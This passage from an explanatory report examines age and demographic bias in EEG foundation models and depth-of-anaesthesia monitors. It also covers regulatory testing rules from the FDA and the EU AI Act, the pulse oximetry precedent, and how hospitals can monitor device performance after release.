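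The four benchmarks' test protocols also do not compare results between men and women or between ethnic groups. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* argues that developers should assume such models are biased until tests show otherwise, because systematic bias tests are so rare. Hospital data tend to over-represent affluent, insured and often White patients, and combining many such collections can repeat the imbalance on a larger scale. Every diagnostic tool built from a model can also inherit its gaps. Developers often cannot tell how well each group is represented in their data, because older collections record age, sex and ethnicity inconsistently or not at all.

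The few existing tests come mostly from signals other than EEG. In the ECG study, the foundation model stayed frozen while the two comparison networks trained fully on the heart-failure data, so the foundation model's smaller racial gap may come from that difference and not from pre-training. Only about 5,600 of the patients were Asian, and about 400 of them developed heart failure. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the models' gaps differed significantly. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compares AUROCs by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer for a brain-imaging model. Most gaps were small, and the main exceptions were between scanner manufacturers on two types of MRI scan. Most of the pre-training scans came from Siemens scanners. A comparable test of an EEG model would need to report results by amplifier and electrode type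 as well as by age, sex and ethnicity.

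## Approving and monitoring a device: the example of anaesthesia monitors

Anaesthetists already adjust drug doses using a number that a monitor calculates from the EEG, so operating theatres are one of the few places to study how a single formula works in adults of every age. Their records are also unusually complete, with age, drug dose and monitor output stored together for thousands of patients.

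### From forehead EEG to one number

A depth-of-anaesthesia monitor records EEG through a strip of electrodes on the forehead and displays an index that falls as the anaesthetic takes effect. On two common systems, the Bispectral Index (BIS) and GE HealthCare's Entropy module, anaesthetists aim for a reading between 40 and 60. Readings above that range suggest the patient needs more anaesthetic, and readings below it suggest the patient needs less.

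Most manufacturers keep their formulas secret, but the Entropy module's principle is public. Let p_i be the share of the signal's power at frequency i, out of N frequencies. The spectral entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln N,

which is 1 when the power is spread evenly over all frequencies and 0 when it all lies at one. Anaesthetics concentrate the power in slow waves and the alpha band, so entropy falls. Ebensperger, Kreuzer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of age on the reliability of GE Entropy™ module indices*, describe the module's three outputs:

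- State entropy covers 0.8 to 32 Hz on a scale from 0 to 91. This is the reading that should lie between 40 and 60.
- Response entropy covers 0.8 to 47 Hz on a scale from 0 to 100, and so includes signals from the facial muscles. If it exceeds state entropy by 10 or more, the patient may be close to waking.
- The suppression ratio is the share of time in which the EEG is almost flat. Too much anaesthetic produces burst suppression, in which flat stretches alternate with bursts of activity. A ratio of 5 means three flat seconds in a minute.

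Entropy depends only on the shape of the spectrum. Suppose four frequency ranges hold 70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of an anaesthetised young patient's EEG power, which gives an entropy of 0.62. An equally anaesthetised older patient with a flatter spectrum, say 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, has an entropy of 0.87 and so appears much closer to wakefulness.

BIS has the same weakness for a similar reason. According to Hight, Obert and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation entropy is not an age-independent parameter for EEG-based anesthesia monitoring*, reverse engineering has shown that fast frequencies contribute heavily to BIS. They describe the indices as "one-size-fits-all" for adults, because the calculation ignores the patient's age and the drug. The German Narcotrend monitor is a partial exception, since it takes the patient's age as an input but may use it only for children.

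### The same reading at 30 and at 80

Under anaesthesia, older people's EEG is weaker and relatively faster than younger people's, in addition to the flattening with age already seen when they are awake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in the EEG Power Spectrum and Cross-Frequency Coupling Patterns*, compared 21 patients aged 20 to 38 with 20 aged 65 to 75, all on about the same age-adjusted dose of the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane. Before the operation, power in each band was similar in the two groups. During the operation, power from the delta to the beta band rose in both groups, but much less in the older one.

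To show that a reading means something different at different ages, researchers need a sign of the patient's state that does not come from the EEG. *The effect of age on electroencephalogram measures of anesthesia hypnosis* (Biggs, Boncompte and colleagues, 2022) used the moment when a patient stopped responding to voice, gentle shaking and a touch on the eyelashes. Thirty patients received a slow infusion of the drug propofol. When they stopped responding, BIS averaged 59 in the 18 patients under 65 and 77 in the 12 older ones, although the estimated propofol concentration in the brain was similar in both groups.

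If these values are normally distributed, about 67% of the older patients had stopped responding by the time BIS fell to 70, compared with about 20% of the younger ones. This is concept shift, and it gives an anaesthetist who sees a BIS of 70 in an unresponsive 80-year-old a reason to increase the dose.

### The Munich records

Ebensperger and colleagues looked for this problem in the routine care records of 14,770 adults who had general anaesthesia at a Munich hospital in 2016 and 2017. The hospital had stored the Entropy module's outputs every ten seconds, along with the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath.

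Comparing doses across ages requires a correction. Anaesthetists measure gas doses against the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts. It falls by about 6% per decade after the age of 40, according to the review *Ageing and anaesthetic sensitivity*. The Munich researchers therefore divided each patient's concentration by

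MAC at 40 × 10^(−0.00269 × (age − 40)),

which is 22% lower at age 80 than at age 40. The table gives the values of their fitted straight lines at two ages.

| | Age 30 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average state entropy | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| Gas dose, as a multiple of the MAC for that age | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Readings below 40 ("deep anaesthesia") | 62% | 51% |
| Readings of 40 to 60 ("adequate") with a suppression ratio of 5 or more | 0.4% | 3.4% |
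| Total time with that combination | almost none | 2 minutes |
| Readings that signalled arousal | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The index rose with age, although older patients received slightly more anaesthetic for their age. By the index alone, older patients appeared to be dosed better, because fewer of their readings were too low. However, their EEG was partly flat for more of the time that the index was in the "adequate" range. They also had more readings that indicated arousal, so the module gave more warnings in both directions.

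The average index rises by only about two points across a 50-year age range, too little to change an anaesthetist's decision. The contradictory readings matter more, but they are uncommon even at age 80. During suppression, the average state entropy was about 30 in older patients and 15 to 25 in those aged 20 to 40, so in most cases the reading was still low. The fitted line for contradictory readings is below zero at ages under 23, so its value at 30 is approximate.

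The correlations make the effect of age look far stronger than it is for individual patients. Ebensperger and colleagues report an R² of 0.45 between age and state entropy, and 0.73 between age and contradictory readings, but they fitted these lines to the average for each year of age. Averaging about 200 patients removes most of the variation between people. If individual patients' average readings had a standard deviation of 10 points, a slope of 0.045 points a year would explain about 1% of the variation between patients, but nearly two thirds of the variation between the averages for each year of age.

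The records did not include raw EEG, propofol or opioid doses, or the type of operation. Older patients may have received less muscle relaxant, which could account for some of the arousal signals. The module calculates the suppression ratio and the entropy values over different time windows, so some contradictions may be timing mismatches. Three of the five researchers are named on patents for EEG monitoring methods, and one of the patents concerns EEG spectra and age.

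### Other monitors, other slopes

Ni, Cooter and colleagues (2019), in *Paradox of age*, had found the same pattern with BIS in 4,699 patients over 30. The gas dose fell by 3.0% per decade of age, while the dose that patients needed fell by 6.5%. Older patients therefore received more gas relative to their needs, which should have lowered their BIS, but it was higher. The relationship was weak among individuals, with a rank correlation of 0.15 between age and BIS.

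Giving several monitors the same EEG is the best way to separate differences between their formulas from differences between patients. In *The influence of age on EEG-based anaesthesia indices*, Obert, Schweizer and colleagues replayed recordings from 180 patients through five commercial monitors.

| Monitor | Source | Patients | Change in the index per decade of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, Entropy and qCON | Obert and colleagues | 180 | +1.9 to +2.6 |
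| Narcotrend | Obert and colleagues | 180 | +0.6, possibly chance |
| Treaton | Obert and colleagues | 180 | −0.9 |
| Entropy (state entropy) | Ebensperger and colleagues | 14,770 | +0.45 |

Across a 50-year age difference, the replayed indices rise by 10 to 13 points, several times the rise in Munich, possibly because the Munich anaesthetists could see the index and act on it. If they gave more drug whenever it looked high, the average index would stay nearly level and the bias would affect the doses instead. A hospital that checks only the average index in each age group could therefore miss the bias.

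In *Age, minimum alveolar concentration and choice of depth of sedation monitor*, Hight, Schanderhazi and colleagues (2021) studied 909 heart-surgery patients in Bern, whose gas doses fell with age almost exactly as those of Ni's patients had. The Narcotrend index, by contrast, fell by 3 points per decade, the expected direction in patients who receive relatively more anaesthetic. Age explained only 10% of the variation, and 77% of the patients were men. Still, the two Narcotrend results suggest that the paradox comes from how some manufacturers process the EEG, and that choosing better features could avoid much of it.

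The indices still respond to real differences in depth. *EEG-Derived Entropy Monitoring During Propofol Sedation for ERCP* covers patients sedated for an endoscopic examination of the bile ducts. Three minutes after propofol, state entropy was lower in older patients (rank correlation −0.61), which fits their greater sensitivity to the drug. When doses are not reduced enough for age, the drug's effect can outweigh the formula's bias.

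### Is permutation entropy independent of age?

One proposed solution is to use a measure that does not change with age, such as permutation entropy, which is calculated from the order of neighbouring voltages instead of the power spectrum. A program ranks the voltages in every run of m consecutive samples. With m = 5 there are 120 possible orders, and the measure is the entropy of how often each occurs, divided by its maximum. In Biggs and colleagues' data, its value when patients stopped responding was 0.721 in younger patients and 0.724 in older ones.

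Hight and colleagues disputed this with recordings of 321 patients from two earlier studies. Permutation entropy rose with age for almost every setting they tried, but not when they kept only a narrow band of frequencies. They attributed the earlier null result to a small sample and the division of patients into two age groups.

The sizes of the differences partly support them. With the same settings as Biggs and colleagues, the difference between patients over 65 and younger ones was about 0.03 in one data set and 0.02 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in Biggs's data runs from about −0.02 to +0.02, so that study could not rule out a difference of about 0.02.

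Biggs and colleagues also compared patients who had just reached the same behavioural state, while Hight and colleagues compared patients under steady anaesthesia, without testing their responses. In Hight's data, propofol concentrations fell with age and the age effect was largest in patients on propofol, so lower drug levels could explain part of it. But the effect also appeared with anaesthetic gases, whose age-adjusted dose did not change significantly with age. It is safer to assume that permutation entropy depends on age, though perhaps less than BIS does. A larger study that compares permutation entropy with patients' responses at every age could settle the question.

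### Does following the monitor help older patients?

The main hope for older patients is that monitoring will reduce postoperative delirium, a state of confusion in the days after surgery. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Association Between Intraoperative Electroencephalogram Burst Suppression and Postoperative Delirium in Non-cardiac Surgery*, links burst suppression to delirium, with an odds ratio of 1.73 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.90). This association does not show that preventing suppression prevents delirium, because a vulnerable brain could be prone to both.

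The ENGAGES-Canada trial, reported in *Electroencephalography-Guided Anesthesia and Delirium in Older Adults After Cardiac Surgery* (2024), tested this directly by randomly assigning 1,140 patients aged 60 or over at four hospitals to EEG guidance or usual care. Guidance lowered the median gas dose from 0.80 to 0.66 MAC and the median time in suppression from 11.7 to 4.0 minutes, but delirium occurred in 18% of each group (102 of 562 patients with guidance and 103 of 569 without). The investigators, quoted by WashU Medicine, concluded that the pain and inflammation of surgery are more likely causes than the anaesthetic. An earlier American trial, ENGAGES, had not supported EEG guidance either, according to the review *Recent Advances in Preventing and Managing Postoperative Delirium*.

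Pooled results are more favourable but less reliable. *Effect of electroencephalogram-guided anesthesia on postoperative delirium in older adults after surgery* (Da, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 trials with 7,441 patients. It puts the relative risk of delirium at 0.76 in the text and 0.85 in the summary table. The raw delirium rates were 14.9% with guidance and 17.7% without, which gives a ratio of 0.84 and implies one case avoided for every 36 patients. One of the trials gave both groups a BIS monitor and varied only the target (50 or 35), so it did not compare guidance with usual care.

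Chen et al. (2026) analysed trials of guidance separately from trials that compared depths of anaesthesia. In nine trials of guidance in older patients, the odds ratio for delirium was 0.76 (0.60 to 1.06), which could be due to chance. In the two trials that compared depths, deep anaesthesia multiplied the odds of delirium by 1.79 (1.20 to 2.67). Six trials of guidance in adults of mixed ages gave an odds ratio of 0.43. The difference between 0.43 and 0.76 is only borderline significant, and the trials differed in many other ways, so they don't establish that guidance works less well in older patients.

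Drug consumption hints more clearly that the index is less useful in older patients. *"A real-world evidence" in reduction of volatile anesthetics by BIS-guided anesthesia* compares hourly sevoflurane use with and without BIS guidance in routine practice. Guided patients used 15% less at ages 21 to 40, 8% less at 41 to 60 and 3% less at 61 to 80. Above 80 they used 8% more, but that group had only 73 guided patients, so the increase could be due to chance. An index that reads too high in older patients would produce such a trend. The figures for desflurane, another gas, fit the trend less well, because the largest saving was in the 13 guided patients over 80.

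Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026) argue in *Making brain monitoring routine* that hospitals should monitor the EEG in all patients. They concede that large trials reduced suppression without consistently affecting delirium, but point out that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, became standard without proof that they save lives. Regulators clear oximeters on technical accuracy alone.

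The comparison is limited because researchers can check an oximeter against a sample of arterial blood, but no equivalent reference exists for depth of anaesthesia. Healthy volunteers who received a muscle relaxant while fully awake had BIS and entropy readings in the range for adequate anaesthesia. Berger-Estilita and colleagues advise against relying on a single number and recommend that anaesthetists also read the raw EEG and its spectrum.

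### The ages for which EEG detectors are approved

In the United States, most EEG software reaches the market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The clearance specifies which patients the product is intended for. Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA records online, lists this information for several seizure detectors, including *Persyst 15 EEG Review and Analysis Software*, *encevis (2.1)* and *REMI-AI Rapid Detection Module*.

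| Software | Purpose | Approved ages |
|---|---|---|
| Persyst 15 | Marks possible seizures | 18 and over |
| encevis 2.1 | Marks possible seizures | 18 and over |
| Ceribell Status Epilepticus Monitor | Diagnoses prolonged seizures | 18 and over |
| REMI-AI | Detects possible seizures outside intensive care | 6 and over |
| Ceribell Seizure Detection Software | Marks possible seizures | 1 and over |
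| Ceribell Clarity, newer version | Detects seizures | Pre-term newborns to adults |

The FDA (2025) cleared Ceribell's software for patients aged one and over in April 2025, and Ceribell (2025) announced clearance for newborns that November. Most of these products assist a clinician who also reads the EEG. For example, the FDA's form for autoSCORE, which marks epileptic spikes, describes it as software "to aid neurologists in the assessment of EEG".

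The lower age limits reflect how much a child's EEG differs from an adult's. None of the ranges in the table has an upper limit, so the same adult clearance covers a 19-year-old and a 95-year-old, even though the anaesthesia monitors' errors occurred at the upper end of the age range.

For the April 2025 clearance, Ceribell tested its seizure-detection software on 1,701 patients, according to Innolitics. Of these, 450 were aged 1 to 11, 392 were 12 to 17 and 859 were adults. The software passed if the lower confidence limit for the share of expert-marked seizures it found was at least 70% and the upper limit for its false alarm rate was at most 0.446 an hour, or about 11 a day.

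Such a rule is easier to pass with a large sample. If a tenth of the patients in each group had one seizure each, the software would have to find about 82% of the seizures in the 45 affected younger children to pass in that group, but about 79% in the 86 affected adults. The age groups are also wide. The EEG changes so much in early childhood that good results in schoolchildren could hide poor results in toddlers. Similarly, a single adult group can hide poorer results in 80-year-olds.

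### What regulators require on representative data

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for devices that use AI. It recommended that manufacturers test on data representative of the intended patients and report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and other relevant characteristics, such as the clinical site. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, and this draft set no maximum performance gap between groups.

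The FDA can also approve changes to a model in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes which parts of the model the manufacturer may alter and how it will test each new version. The FDA's entry for Ceribell's software shows that the agency authorised such a plan, and REMI-AI has one too. These plans could let a manufacturer correct an age bias without a new application. They also mean that a hospital may have tested a version it no longer uses.

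European law is more explicit. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale, which includes most software that informs a diagnosis. Training and test data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom doctors will use the system. Providers must examine the data for bias, and the instructions must give the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. The Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias.

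These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set their start date as August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. The Act sets no maximum gap in performance between groups. It would probably not cover most anaesthesia monitors now in use, because it applies to older high-risk systems only after a significant design change, and a fixed formula may not count as AI. The devices with the best-documented age bias would then stay under the ordinary rules for medical devices.

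### Pulse oximetry and darker skin

Regulators' demands can change once researchers publish results by group, as happened with pulse oximetry. An oximeter shines two wavelengths of light through the skin and measures how much of each the blood absorbs to estimate the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Melanin, the main skin pigment, also absorbs light. Charpignon, Carrel and colleagues note in *Going beyond the means* (2023) that researchers had known of differences between patient groups for over four decades.

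The FDA's older rule for testing new oximeters required at least two people, or 15% of the participants, to have "darkly pigmented skin", without saying how to measure that. Manufacturers had to keep the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, to about 3 percentage points over all participants. Suppose an oximeter has an error of 2 points in people with light skin and 6 points in people with dark skin, who make up 15% of the test. Its overall error is

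√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × 6²) = 2.97,

so it passes. If a quarter of the participants had dark skin, the error would be 3.5 and it would fail.

In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients' samples and 3.6% of the White patients'. The FDA responded by warning doctors, but in 2023 Charpignon and colleagues were still criticising the lack of clear testing rules. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance that raised the recommended minimum number of participants from 10 to 150, with at least a quarter in each of three ranges on a standard skin-tone scale. It also recommended that manufacturers test whether accuracy differs between skin tones.

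The draft replaced a token minimum with quotas, a loose description with a measured scale, and a single overall error with a comparison between groups. All three changes would suit EEG devices. The equivalent of skin tone would be age, in narrow bands that extend past 80, and a measured property of the electrode contact, such as impedance, which would be used instead of race.

### Watching a device after release

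Approval tests cannot include every kind of patient, amplifier and ward, so a hospital needs its own record of how a device performs. For each use, the hospital can store the software version, the amplifier, the patient's age and sex, the impedance, whether the recording was usable, the score and the action that staff took. A dashboard can show the number of patients in each group, the share of unusable recordings and the share of patients flagged, with uncertainty intervals. The hospital can update these figures weekly without diagnoses, but they have the same limitations as the tests on unlabelled signals described earlier.

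Some devices also let hospitals check one output against another. The Munich team found its contradictory readings in data that the monitors had stored automatically in 2016 and 2017, but published the results only in 2025. A hospital could count such readings for each age band every month. For BIS and Entropy, it should review gas doses alongside the index, since anaesthetists who adjust doses to follow a biased index may hide its bias.

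Diagnoses come after the model's predictions, and some patients never receive one. Delirium appears within days, but dementia may take a year or more to confirm, so a dashboard should show which month's patients each accuracy figure describes. Doctors also investigate flagged patients more often than the rest, which distorts the figures. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 80 ill people and 180 healthy ones. Doctors investigate everyone it flags but only a random tenth of the others, and find 2 ill and 72 healthy people in that tenth. Calculated from the investigated patients alone, sensitivity would appear to be about 98% and specificity about 29%.

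| | Flagged | Not flagged, investigated | Apparent result | Result after counting each unflagged person ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 2 | Sensitivity 98% | 80% |
| Healthy | 180 | 72 | Specificity 29% | 80% |

If doctors investigate unflagged older patients more often than younger ones, the model's apparent sensitivity will be lower for older patients even when it works equally well for both groups. The hospital should therefore fully examine a random sample of unflagged patients from each group and weight the results by the share it examined. The sample has to be large, because in this example the corrected sensitivity depends on two people.

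Alarm limits should be in place before the first patient. Waiting for a yearly report delays the discovery of a problem, while reacting to every bad week produces constant false alarms. A cumulative sum chart is a compromise. Suppose a model should miss 20% of ill people in a group, and a rate of 40% would be unacceptable. Each time the hospital learns the diagnosis of an ill patient, it updates a score S:

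S_new = max(0, S_old + w),

where w is ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69 if the model missed the patient and ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 if it did not. An alarm sounds when S reaches 3. By a standard approximation, a model that really misses 40% triggers it after about 25 ill patients on average, and one that still misses 20% gives a false alarm about once in 300.

A group with 50 ill patients a year would reach 25 in six months, but a group with five a year would take five years. No hospital can monitor a group that small alone. Manufacturers can pool results from all the hospitals that use the same version, and the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data throughout the product's life.

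An alarm should start a review of the equipment, the patients and the labels. The hospital also needs to decide in advance what would lead it to restrict the device.

| Finding | Restriction |
|---|---|
| The patient is outside the approved ages, or the group was missing from the test data | No automatic result for that group until a local test is complete |
| Unusable recordings become common in one group | Staff repeat the recording with other electrodes, and a specialist reads it |
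| The index is "adequate" during suppression more often than the agreed limit | Staff stop using the index as a target for that age band and rely on the raw EEG and the gas dose |
| Review confirms low sensitivity in a group | A negative result no longer rules out disease in that group, but a flag still leads to an examination |
| The software version or amplifier changes | Earlier accuracy figures no longer count, and a short parallel test comes first |

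Restricting a device for one group is justified only if those patients get something better instead. A seizure detector that misses a third of older patients' seizures may still be worth using at night in a hospital with no neurologist on duty, if staff know about the misses. In anaesthesia, the alternative is to read the raw EEG, which takes training. Ebensperger and colleagues recommend that anaesthetists learn to read it and learn how it changes with age, and they cite a Norwegian survey in which 86% of anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists wanted more training in reading it.
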